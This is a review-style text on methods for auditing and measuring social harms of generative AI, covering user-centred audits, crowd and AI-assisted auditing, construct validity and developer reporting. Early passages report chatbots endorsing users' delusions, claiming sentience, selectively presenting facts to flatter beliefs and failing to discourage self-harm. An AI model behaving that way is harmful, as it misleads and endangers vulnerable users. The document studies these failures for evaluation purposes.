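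*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of conversation length by replaying passages from 18 of these users' logs to other models. Each model received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, replies failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time. That rose to 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the passage. Part of the increase may come from a change in the sample, because only long conversations had that many earlier messages. Still, an assessor who tests such a message on its own will probably underestimate the risk.

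Memory and personalisation can change a chatbot's answer even to a short question. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 people paste the same prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and also sent those prompts to the underlying models without any memory. When asked to recommend companies, the models without memory named Tesla 93% of the time, while the users' chatbots named it 35% of the time. Varied recommendations aren't a harm in themselves, the models are now old, and the apps' hidden instructions may explain some of the gap. But the test shows that results from a model without memory may not match those from the product people use.

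### Auditing at the level of one person's interactions

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) concludes from such evidence that audits should follow the user's own interactions. Cha focuses on "experiential" harms, which people can recognise for themselves and which leave them feeling worse, and sets aside slurs and other content that almost everyone agrees is harmful. Cha argues that current audits tend to make three assumptions that hide experiential harms.

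One assumption behind testing before release is that an assessor can specify harm without observing real use. But a simulated conversation with no history will miss any harm that emerges as the system adapts to a particular user.

Audits also tend to assume that the same things harm every member of a group. Cha cites a study in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black people, and *Little Women* to people with names associated with women. Some recipients might be pleased, while others might feel stereotyped.

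Harm can also change over time, so a single test at launch may miss it. Someone may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of food from their culture, but come to find them reductive after repeated reminders of where their family is from.

Cha objects to relying on personalisation to learn what each user minds, because this would put most of the work on the people whom the default settings suit least. They would have to put up with more bad replies before the system adapted, and reveal more about themselves to correct it. If they refused personalisation, they would be left with defaults designed for the majority. Another model can't easily predict what users dislike either. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges tried to predict which outputs of a personalised research tool had dissatisfied its users, and did no better than always guessing the more common answer.

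Cha proposes letting users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation, explain why if they wish, and have the mark affect later replies. To share the work, users could also browse descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences and adopt, edit or reject them, but nobody should have to take part to be safe.

This position paper doesn't test the proposal. A reporting button could catch the reductive food suggestions, but it would help the people in the chat logs much less. Someone in love with a chatbot that claims to be sentient is unlikely to report the claim. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user by selecting facts that support what the user already thinks, which leaves the user with no false statement to report.

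If the marks changed later replies, they could even make a delusion worse, because a user could mark every disagreement as harmful until the chatbot stopped disagreeing. A safer design would let the marks adjust tone and assumptions about identity, but not warnings about danger or factual corrections. Developers should also accept reports from relatives, who may be the first to notice a change in the user.

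### WeAudit

Other researchers have tried to make users better at finding harm. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into two overlapping loops. In the "investigate" loop, users explore prompts, inspect the outputs, reflect on them using their own experience, and report what they find. In the "deliberate" loop, which also includes reflecting and reporting, users discuss one another's reports and other people verify them. A discussion can lead users to try new prompts.

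The researchers built a website around this process and had 45 students use it to audit the image generator Stable Diffusion. The website could show the results of two prompts side by side. This helped one student, who saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until they appeared next to pictures of "Indian people" that were of much better quality. Of the 164 reports, 74% involved a comparison between prompts. The study had no group without the feature, so it doesn't prove that comparison works better.

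The website also offered examples from earlier expert audits. Students who viewed more examples reported more harms per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but many of their reports were variations on those examples. About 69% of the tags for affected groups were "race" or "gender", even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Users' reports can therefore repeat the emphasis of their training.

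To verify the reports, 84 crowd workers judged whether they could understand why the reporter found an output harmful. On average, 80% of them could. In a few cases, most of the crowd workers didn't understand a harm that every member of the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that these reports came from people whose groups were poorly represented among the crowd workers.

### AI help for human auditors

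*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) adapts WeAudit into a workflow called Human-Agent Audit Collaboration. The workflow has three phases and six activities, and AI does part or all of some activities.

| Phase | Activity | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Explore: choose what to ask | AI suggests prompts; the auditor uses, edits or ignores them |
| Investigate | Inspect: read the reply and decide what to do next | The auditor alone |
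| Deliberate | Reflect: decide whether something went wrong | AI flags possible failures; the auditor confirms or dismisses them |
| Deliberate | Report: write up the finding | AI drafts; the auditor edits and submits |
| Interpret | Synthesise: group findings from many audits | AI alone |
| Interpret | Review: decide which findings matter | The developer's specialists alone |

In the evaluation, 71 students looked for failures in a shopping assistant, spending 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without it, in varying order. The average share of prompts that produced a failure was 4.0% without help and 14.2% with it. About half the students (35) found no failure with or without help.

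It's hard to tell how much of the increase is real, because the auditors decided what counted as a success after seeing the AI's assessments. The AI flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges in the assisted sessions (89%), but the auditors counted only 51 as successful attacks, so they didn't simply accept its assessments. Still, when it flagged an exchange, their report matched its failure type 96% of the time and its severity rating 81% of the time. They rated 43% of the assisted exchanges as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% of the unassisted ones.

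Even prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the assisted sessions (12.9%) than in the unassisted ones (4.4%). The students may have learned better tactics from the suggestions, or become more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which came from assisted sessions, to distinguish between these explanations.

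The help broadened students' searches, from an average of 2.5 strategies each to 3.3. But the group had already tried every strategy without help, so the gain would probably matter more to an assessor with five auditors than to one with 71. Six students said the suggestions had constrained them, for example by leading them to write prompts in a similar style.

The AI influenced the written reports most. Students submitted 150 of 160 AI drafts unchanged. The assisted reports were about three times as long, and a developer could easily mistake them for fuller testimony. A simple precaution would be to have auditors record their own judgement, and a sentence explaining it, before they see the AI's.

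Both studies took place in university classes, and the students in the second mostly tested single messages. Neither shows what people would report about a chatbot they had used for a year.

### Mining social media

Instead of recruiting participants, researchers can read what people post online. *Move Fast and Mend Things* based its taxonomy of harms on Reddit, starting with 5.7 million posts written in 1,000 forums between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model selected about 575,000 that seemed to describe harm from AI.

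In a check of 50 selected and 50 rejected posts, 70% of the selected posts concerned such harm, which suggests that over 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts don't. The researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure applies only to the check, where half the posts were selected ones. In the full collection, rejected posts far outnumber selected ones, so one wrongly rejected post in 50 could mean that the model missed up to 100,000 relevant posts and found closer to 80% of them.

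The model then labelled each post using a codebook with six features: who suffered the harm, who was using the AI, why the author was posting, how severe the author thought the harm was, what kind of data was involved, and which AI capability was involved. Two researchers checked the labels on 94 posts. They found 80% to 100% of the labels correct for five features, but only 67% for who was using the AI, which many posts left unclear. The sample had only two posts for each possible label, too few to show whether any particular label is reliable. The researchers also saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

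To build the taxonomy, the model extracted short descriptions of problems from the posts, merged similar ones and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Using only the most common descriptions keeps the list manageable but can exclude harms that are rare but serious.

Several of the resulting harms had no equivalent in the MIT taxonomy. Delivery drivers and data labellers complained of unpredictable pay set by algorithms. Office workers described managers who ordered them to use AI and left them to correct its mistakes. The researchers say the MIT taxonomy treats privacy as one risk, while their own list has four privacy risks, including the leaking of company secrets and the use of people's data for training without their consent.

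The most distinctive new harm was grief over the loss of an AI companion, which appeared in about 8,500 posts. These posts surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The researchers say the effect was visible in their data within days. But they created the category from posts collected up to June 2026, so they haven't shown that the method would have detected this harm at the time.

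Reddit posts are weak evidence of how common a harm is. Nobody checked whether the events took place, and the site's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. More than 70% of the posts concern harm to the author, whereas most of the 499 news incidents described earlier harmed people who hadn't used the system. Reddit probably overstates the share of harm that falls on users, and news reports probably understate it. The researchers also count serious anxiety as harm, so a post about a feared leak goes into the same category as one about an actual leak.

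Privacy is a further difficulty. One person posted that they had confided intrusive thoughts to a chatbot and were terrified that the conversations would leak. That post is now research material, which the person probably never expected. The researchers paraphrased their examples and plan to release only summaries, which makes posters harder to trace but isn't the same as getting their consent.

Both problems are worse with chat logs. A log shows what the chatbot wrote, and journalists had confirmed some of the events in the conversations that Moore and colleagues studied. But many participants came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion, so the collection can't show how often chatbots have this effect. Long logs also contain too many personal details to anonymise reliably. For *DelusionEval*, eight team members checked passages by hand after software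 had removed names, and the researchers released only passages of up to 20 messages. Outsiders therefore can't re-examine the longer conversations, which provide the best evidence that length matters.

### News coverage compared with research

Public debate can also show assessors which causes and remedies researchers neglect. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports with 91 research papers. It uses frame analysis, which examines how a text defines a problem, explains its cause, judges it morally and proposes a remedy.

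| | Media sources (28) | Research papers (91) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe representational harm | 12 (43%) | 62 (68%) |
| Describe social-system harm | 21 (75%) | 36 (40%) |
| Recommend reforming how developers build AI | 12 (43%) | 78 (86%) |
| Recommend regulation | 13 (46%) | 5 (5%) |

The media sources discussed unemployment, pollution from data centres, and a finding that Black students were more than twice as likely as white or Latino students to have teachers falsely accuse them of using AI. An audit of a chatbot's outputs would reveal none of these. Twenty-five of the media sources attributed harms to systemic bias, meaning current policies and practices that disadvantage Black people. Fifty-five of the papers attributed harms to biased training data, and 30 papers gave no cause. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who trace a harm only as far as the dataset will recommend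 only a better dataset.

That is plausible, but the choice of sources exaggerates the contrast. The papers came from computing libraries and venues, and over half evaluated models, so it isn't surprising that they proposed technical remedies. A sample from law journals might have produced a very different count. Smith and colleagues also write that no paper recommended regulation, but their own table lists five that did. They acknowledge that journalists writing about Black communities don't necessarily express those communities' views. They found that both the papers and the journalism mostly treated Black people as people to protect, and seldom as people who might decide what AI should do.

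### After a developer receives a report

Deng and colleagues interviewed ten industry specialists, who said they could use the students' reports, particularly the explanations of why an output was harmful and to whom. One specialist would have given extra weight to reports from people who ticked a box saying that the harm was relevant to their own identity. Using a box avoids the need to collect demographic data, but anyone can tick it.

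Specialists don't agree on which reports to handle first. Of the four Park and colleagues interviewed, one started with the most frequent type of failure and another with the most severe. A third would have escalated failures of privacy, fairness or policy even if they were rare. The specialists also wanted to replay a successful attack after a repair, which requires the whole conversation and the model version, details missing from a complaint such as "the chatbot was racist yesterday."

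Neither study traced a report to a change in a product. As Cha points out, the developer decides whether to act, so people who do the work of reporting may not benefit from it. Public pressure sometimes works faster. OpenAI briefly restored GPT-4o after users protested in August 2025. The same month, after press coverage of suicides by teenagers who had used chatbots, it described plans to direct distressed users to crisis services and have people review conversations that indicated a risk of physical harm.

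When a developer says it has fixed a problem, outsiders can check by rerunning old conversations on the new model, but they need to rerun the old model too. Moore and colleagues reran passages from old conversations on both GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, and GPT-5.4. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 50.3% of its new replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. This difference is a better estimate of the improvement than the drop from 86.2%, the rate in the original replies, because the researchers had picked passages where the chatbots behaved badly, so almost any rerun would look better.

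## Joining qualitative findings to quantitative measures

The drop in delusional replies from 50.3% to 15.6% depends on the definition of "delusional" chosen before the replies were counted. If that definition is poor, collecting more outputs will make the percentages more precise, but they will still measure the wrong thing.

Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept its makers say it captures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% included a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

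### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people who evaluate generative AI should learn from social scientists, who have spent decades measuring contested ideas such as democracy and ideology. They adapt a framework by Robert Adcock and David Collier, which has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by a term. For "demeaning text", it takes in every social group and every view of what demeans people.
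2. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that somebody can observe. It includes indicators, such as the number of times a text likens a group to animals, and a rule for combining them.
3. The measurement instruments are the practical tools, such as labelling guidelines, a classifier or a scoring formula.
4. The measurements are the numbers that come out.

Anybody affected can join the argument about meaning that takes place between the first level and the second, while moving from the second to the third is mostly technical work. Wallach and colleagues want to keep the two steps apart because someone without technical training can easily tell whether a definition leaves out an insult, but would struggle to find the same gap in a classifier's code.

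Evaluators often skip from the first level to the third. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping, define a stereotype only broadly, so the crowd workers who helped build them had to rely on their own understanding and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. A model's score then mixes several concepts. A low score could mean that the model rarely stereotypes people or that the crowd workers had a narrow idea of stereotyping, and critics have no definite claim to dispute.

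### Older workers in generated text

Suppose a company plans to sell a writing assistant that produces staff newsletters and training stories, and an assessor wants to know how often its output demeans older workers. The figures in this example are invented.

The background concept is very wide. It could include insults, jokes about computers, pity, or leaving older people out of stories about promotion, and "older" could start at 40 or at 65. To narrow it, the assessor interviews 20 people over 50, including some who have lost jobs and some who have changed careers. They complain mostly about stories in which older workers can't learn, block younger colleagues' careers, or need others to make their decisions. They don't mind if a character has a bad back, retires, or meets an ageist manager, as long as the story doesn't present the manager as right.

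Under the assessor's systematised concept, a text demeans older workers if it presents any of these three traits as a result of being over 50. Each trait is an indicator, scored as present or absent. Wallach and colleagues instead add up occurrences in their own example. Doing that here would distinguish a text with one slight from a text with ten, but it would also give long texts more chances to score.

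The assessor draws 400 requests at random from a large pool of realistic requests that mention older workers, and generates one text for each. Two people over 50 label each text independently, and a third settles disputes. Their main instrument is a rubric with a definition, examples and near misses for each indicator. One near miss is a text in which an older worker finds the new software as confusing as everyone else in the office does.

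The labellers find that 48 of the 400 texts are demeaning, a rate of 12%. The usual 95% confidence interval is:

0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.12 ± 0.03

The assessor can report a rate of roughly 9% to 15% for requests like these. This range accounts only for random sampling error, not for errors caused by a faulty rubric. It would be too narrow if the 400 texts had come from 40 requests repeated ten times each, because texts written for the same request tend to resemble one another.

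The assessor therefore draws 100 of the 352 texts that the labellers passed and shows them to ten of the original interviewees and ten new people. They object to 15, all because the texts contain backhanded praise. In one, a 58-year-old learns to use a spreadsheet and her colleagues applaud. Nobody insults her, and the rubric has no entry for admiration, but the applause makes sense only if everyone expected her to fail. The first interviews may have missed this form because people who are asked about demeaning stories remember the insults, and backhanded praise is easier to recognise than to recall.

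If 15% of all the passed texts share this fault, that adds about 53 to the original 48, and the rate rises from 12% to about 25%. This estimate is rough, since a sample of 100 leaves the 15% uncertain by about seven percentage points either way. The assessor should add a fourth indicator and have the labellers relabel all 400 texts, as well as the texts from earlier versions of the product. Otherwise, the change of rubric will make it look as if the model suddenly got worse.

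The fourth form also occurs outside the example. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) analysed 594 stories by Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B about everyday matters such as online banking and career growth. Even positive stories sometimes presented older people's achievements as surprising, or had other characters make decisions for them.

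### Seven checks on a measure

Wallach and colleagues list seven ways to question a measure's validity. The last column applies them to the writing assistant.

| Check | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does it look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the rubric omits slurs |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover what matters and nothing else, and do the instruments follow it? | Participants point out the missing form; an auditor finds that a bug drops one indicator |
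| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same or a similar concept? | A separately built classifier gives similar results |
| Discriminant validity | Does it differ from measures of other concepts? | Gloomy texts don't score highly just for being gloomy |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results fit what people already know about the concept? | Scores are higher on topics where earlier research found more ageism |
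| Predictive validity | Do the results predict related events outside the measure? | High-scoring texts draw more complaints from older readers |
| Consequential validity | What happens because people use the measure? | The company blocks high-scoring texts, and a user can't get help writing about the ageism she has suffered |

Checking convergent validity requires another validated measure, and few exist. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, avoided this problem by comparing groups of benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with technical problems, and checked whether tests of the same concept ranked the models in a similar order. Agreement was often weak for bias, refusal and the ability to detect unsafe content. Some pairs of tests produced almost unrelated rankings, and others produced negatively related ones.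 A shared scoring method, particularly the use of a language model as judge, predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

BBQ is a test of social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. That score produced a ranking of models closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. Desai and colleagues read the questions to find out why. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The correct answer is that it's impossible to tell. A model might choose John because it is sexist or because it reasons badly. A developer could therefore improve the score by making the model better at reasoning without making it less sexist.

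Two tests of bias can agree weakly and both be sound, because "bias" covers many things and the tests may measure different ones. General ability may also push up the correlations between unrelated tests, and the analysis didn't correct for this. The correlations are most useful for deciding which questions to read closely.

### What a text does to a group

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed starting point for defining representational harms. It draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which distinguishes the words somebody utters, what they do in uttering them, and what happens as a result. Somebody who says "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request (the illocutionary act), and the listener may then pass the salt (a perlocutionary effect).

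Corvi and colleagues treat stereotyping, demeaning and erasing as acts, and representational harm as the effect of those acts, which is to further entrench a harmful social hierarchy. An assessor can look for the acts in a model's outputs, but observing many of the effects, such as people withdrawing from public debate, requires studying people over time.

Under their definitions, a stereotyping text treats a group's members as alike and as different from other people, and treats the shared trait as a test of real membership, as in "Older workers are set in their ways." A demeaning text lowers a group's status by setting it apart, but doesn't treat the trait as a test of membership. An erasing text ignores or denies differences that matter, such as a manager's message that everyone must work the same hours and that nobody's health will be an excuse.

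The taxonomy divides these acts into 36 patterns: four for stereotyping, 20 for demeaning and 12 for erasure. One of the demeaning patterns is glorification, which reduces people to a flattering trait such as bravery, and others involve treating adults like children. An assessor who started from this list might have included the spreadsheet applause from the beginning, but only older workers could have confirmed that they mind it.

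Narrower questions may also help labellers agree. FairPrism is a set of 5,000 prompts and AI responses labelled for stereotyping and demeaning content. Its labellers disagreed about the sentence "Keep your daughters locked up!" In the taxonomy, this is an instruction to treat young women like children, which makes it demeaning. Corvi and colleagues expect such precision to increase agreement but didn't test whether it does. Greater precision probably won't settle disputes about values, such as those over pity in DisaBench.

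Stereotypes are harder to count in stories about individuals. FairPrism counts "Sally is terrible at math" as mildly stereotyping, whereas Corvi and colleagues don't count it at all, because the sentence doesn't connect Sally's ability with her being a woman. Their choice is sensible for a single sentence, but generated stories are usually about individuals, and a stereotype may emerge only across many of them, as with the star students and struggling students that Shieh and Monroe-White cite. Corvi and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on single behaviours and don't examine distributions, so an assessor who uses their taxonomy also has to compare outputs with one another.

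### Measures that practitioners can't use

A sound measure is useful only if the people who test products can use it. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, half of them at large technology companies. The interviewees knew of many public datasets and tools, but at most two of them used any given one.

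Some measures weren't useful. According to an earlier version of the study, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), 11 of the 12 interviewees raised problems with validity, and 11 found measures too general for their product. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its texts merely contained words about gender. Six worried that a model may have been trained on the answers to public benchmarks. Another interviewee described getting a number and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?"

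Licences or security rules kept teams from using some other measures that might have been useful, and some teams had no time to search for existing tests. One interviewee's organisation wanted something closer to software testing, with a short list of "the 30 cases that should not fail if we change anything", which large benchmarks don't provide. Several interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they didn't know how to fix. This is understandable in a busy team, but it means that the harms that are hardest to fix may go unmeasured.

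The interviews took place in mid-2024 and can't show how common these problems are. The researchers sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. Still, the complaints are specific enough to act on. The makers of the older-worker rubric could publish the scores of several familiar models, so that a company can tell whether 12% is unusual. They could also let users replace the workplace examples with their own.

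### The January 2026 critique

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026, since revised). They found that 81% tested only for risks that somebody had already specified, so a model could do well on them and still cause harm in a way nobody had thought of. About 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of outputs that passed or failed. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. About 68% tested isolated single messages. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

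They also object to treating a benchmark score as an amount of harm. Halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm that users suffer, and nobody has checked how the two are related. As a partial remedy, they suggest multiplying the failure rate by how often people make the relevant kind of request. If the writing assistant demeans older workers in 12% of the texts that mention them, and one request in 500 mentions them, then about 24 in every 100,000 texts are demeaning.

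The result estimates exposure and doesn't show which model behaves better. In a demonstration with mental-health scenarios for American teenagers, Yu and colleagues estimated that the potential harm in one category was about 14 times as great for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol as for Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5. The estimates differ because far more teenagers are thought to use ChatGPT than Claude, even though 12.5% of each model's replies fell below the standard. Weighting by frequency also makes harm to small groups look negligible, since few requests mention them, so an assessor should publish the unweighted rate for each group too.

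### How raters' judgements differ by group

A single score can also hide whose idea of harm it reflects. As evidence, the critique cites *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), with which it shares two authors. In that study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a model's answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a statistical model of five-point ratings, so they don't mean that 18% fewer men objected.

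Raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases, but this counted a four from one person and a five from another as disagreement. People within the same group often disagreed too, with alphas of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity. Political views and ethnicity made no significant difference to toxicity ratings. All the answers came from one small model without safety training.

Other studies have found different divisions. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that women and men were about equally likely to call an online comment toxic. LGBTQ+ participants had 1.64 times the odds of other participants of doing so, and people who considered religion very important were also more likely to. Rastogi and colleagues found real but small average differences between groups. A score can therefore depend on who does the labelling, but a fixed adjustment for each group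 cannot correct for this. Assessors should report who the labellers were and check how much the result changes when they leave out each group in turn.

Ali and colleagues also found that training models on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training them on majority votes. They attribute this to keeping the disagreement among raters. Part of the gain may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 prompts and answers to vote on.

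### Three ways to combine the methods

In a qualitative-first design, the assessor uses interviews or close reading to decide what to count, as in the older-worker example and DisaBench. This suits harms that nobody has defined well. The result depends on who takes part in the first stage. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), a study of software that rewrites harmful answers, a workshop of three researchers, two project executives and two developers helped choose the rating criteria, which included "business utility". People harmed by the original answers would probably have chosen different criteria.

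A quantitative-first design starts with numbers and uses qualitative work to explain them. Desai and colleagues found odd correlations for BBQ, then read its questions to explain them. The numbers can also determine whom to interview and what to ask, as they did in *User Personas for eHealth Regarding the Self-Management of Depressive Symptoms*, a health study. If the writing assistant demeaned older workers in 30% of stories about technology and 5% of stories about sales, the assessor could interview people who had retrained in technical jobs. This design works well when a measure already exists, but the assessor will follow up only what that measure can detect.

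In a parallel design, researchers do the qualitative and quantitative work at the same time and compare the results. Sojib and colleagues converted their stories into lists of numbers to see whether stories with no stated age were closer to those about younger or older adults. They had Claude Opus 5.5 record each main character's age and who solved the character's problem, and they also analysed stories qualitatively. A parallel design is quicker than a sequential one, but if reading the stories reveals a new form of harm, the counts won't include it until someone codes the stories again.

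### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Claim | Qualitative work | Quantitative work |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | One well-understood example is enough | Can find rare cases among many outputs, once somebody has described what to look for |
| Meaning | Can explain why an output hurts, whom it hurts, and why people disagree | Can show how many people share an interpretation |
| Prevalence | Can't give a reliable rate | Gives a rate with a margin of error, for the kind of requests sampled |
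| Comparison | Reveals differences in kind, such as one model insulting people and another patronising them | Reveals differences in amount, including some too small for a reader to notice |
| Change over time | Can detect new forms of harm and changing norms | Can show whether a known form has become rarer, if the measure stays the same |

Counting patterns across many outputs can reveal harms that no single output shows. When Sojib and colleagues left the character's age out of the prompt, the models usually wrote stories about younger adults, and middle-aged protagonists were largely absent.

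Companies also update products too often to hold new workshops each time. They can instead use regression testing, in which a developer reruns the same tests after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. These tests need more outputs than people tend to expect. If the writing assistant's rate falls from 12% to 9% in a new sample of 400, chance could easily explain the difference. The assessor would need about 1,600 texts from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. Only automatic labelling makes samples this large affordable, so it is worth paying to check the labels against people's judgements.

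Numbers also make it easier to hold a developer to account. A company can dismiss one demeaning story as a fluke, but it's harder to dismiss a rate that anyone can reproduce from a published rubric. A customer can write a maximum rate into a contract. The assessor should keep some of the prompts private so that the developer can't train the model on the test.

### When the two kinds of evidence conflict

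Two results on age appear to contradict each other. *BiasLab* (2026) tested whether ten models agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older ones, and whether they agreed with the reverse. Nine leaned towards older workers, though mostly only slightly. Yet the stories that Sojib and colleagues read often portrayed older adults through loss, familiar routines and help from younger people.

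Both findings can be right, because one study asked models for an opinion on hiring and the other examined the stories they wrote about older people's lives. A model could reject an openly ageist statement and still write patronising stories, as people do. The studies also used different sets of models, and the stories covered much more than work. A company shouldn't cite the hiring result as proof that its writing assistant respects older workers, because that study measured stated opinions rather than how models write about older people.

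*Beyond integration*, an article on mixed-methods research, advises against automatically asking which dataset is correct when findings conflict. The conflict may come from differences in the concepts, samples, subgroups or dates involved. *The Iterative Convergent Design for Mobile Health Usability Testing* repeats advice to gather more data or reanalyse the existing data.

Sometimes one method is less sensitive than another. *'It just wasn't going to be heard'* compared ways of involving people with diabetes and health professionals in planning research. Participants said in a questionnaire that they had felt comfortable expressing their opinions at all three meetings. In interviews, however, they said they had felt uncomfortable at the joint meeting of patients and professionals, and observers' notes supported this. An assessor with only the questionnaire might have recommended more joint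 meetings.

Suppose a new version of the writing assistant halves the rate of demeaning texts, but older workers think the assistant has got worse. The assessor should first check that both findings concern the same version and the same kinds of request. The assessor should then read the texts that participants disliked and look for forms of demeaning language missing from the rubric, since the developer may have removed the insults but made the model more patronising. If there are none, the assessor can mix old and new texts, hide which is which, and ask participants to compare them. People who have spent weeks discussing ageism may have become stricter judges, but then they would object to the old texts just as much. If they still prefer the old version, the assessor should publish both findings and tell the company that the lower rate isn't yet evidence of an improvement.

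## What developers publish about social impact

Organisations that adopt a language model often rely on the developer's test results instead of running their own. Those results usually appear in a model card or system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and limitations. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much these documents report and compared that with what outsiders publish.

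### Scoring 186 release reports

The researchers collected the release reports of 186 models from more than 50 developers. They added 248 later sources, including peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of these (third-party evaluation) and developers produced 17 (first-party evaluation). In the other 20, a developer tested its own models alongside other companies' models.

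They scored the reporting in each of the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues list for base systems:

- 0 means no evaluation.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as "we check for bias".
- 2 means concrete results, but too little about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand the evaluation and put its results in context.

For environmental and financial costs, a report could also score 1 by naming the chip type or running time, which a reader might use to estimate the cost.

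Sixteen volunteers scored the items. When two of them scored the same item independently, they agreed 85% of the time, so the scores are fairly reliable. But the scores measure how much detail a developer published, not the quality of its evaluations. A developer could earn a 3 for carefully documenting its results on BBQ, the bias test whose scores partly reflect reasoning ability, while one with an excellent unpublished study would get a 0.

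Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The published counts also show which topics each group covers. A source that tested ten models counts ten times in the last column.

| Category | Release reports that mention it (of 186) | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Disparate performance | 65 (35%) | 386 |
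| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 15 (8.06%) | 0 |

The gap between the developers' average of 0.77 and the outside evaluations' 2.64 partly reflects how the researchers counted. A release report scores 0 for each category it omits, whereas a third-party study seems to count only in the categories it covers. The 0.77 also appears to include reports that developers published after release. The 186 release reports alone average about 0.56, but judging from the published figures, they average about 1.7 in the categories they mention. So roughly half of the gap between release reports and outside evaluations comes from omitted categories, and the rest from developers' less detailed descriptions of what they did. Some of this difference in detail is to be expected,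 because the researchers accepted only peer-reviewed papers from outsiders, and reviewers tend to insist on a description of the method.

Scores also differ widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.51 for Anthropic. The three xAI releases scored 0 in every category. These averages cover several years of releases, so they may not reflect a company's current practice.

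### Falling detail on bias and environmental cost

Release reports have become less detailed on environmental costs and bias in particular. The average quarterly score for environmental costs fell from about 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 over the same period.

A change in who releases models could produce such a decline, since the 2022 figures cover only 17 models and many new companies have since entered the field. But Reuel and colleagues also compared each developer's releases over time. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. Google's and Anthropic's reporting declined in a similar way. These comparisons make it much less likely that newcomers explain the whole decline.

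The trend for bias is less steady than the one for environmental costs. In the third quarter of 2025, the average score for bias rose to 1.09, its highest since early 2023. That quarter had only 11 models, so the rise could be a blip or the start of a recovery. Because data collection ended in October 2025, the study can't show which it was or how developers have reported on their 2026 models.

Developers publish some information about social impact well after a model's release. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing it. Late results are still useful to researchers, but by then many customers have already chosen a model and built products on it.

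### Facts that only developers can supply

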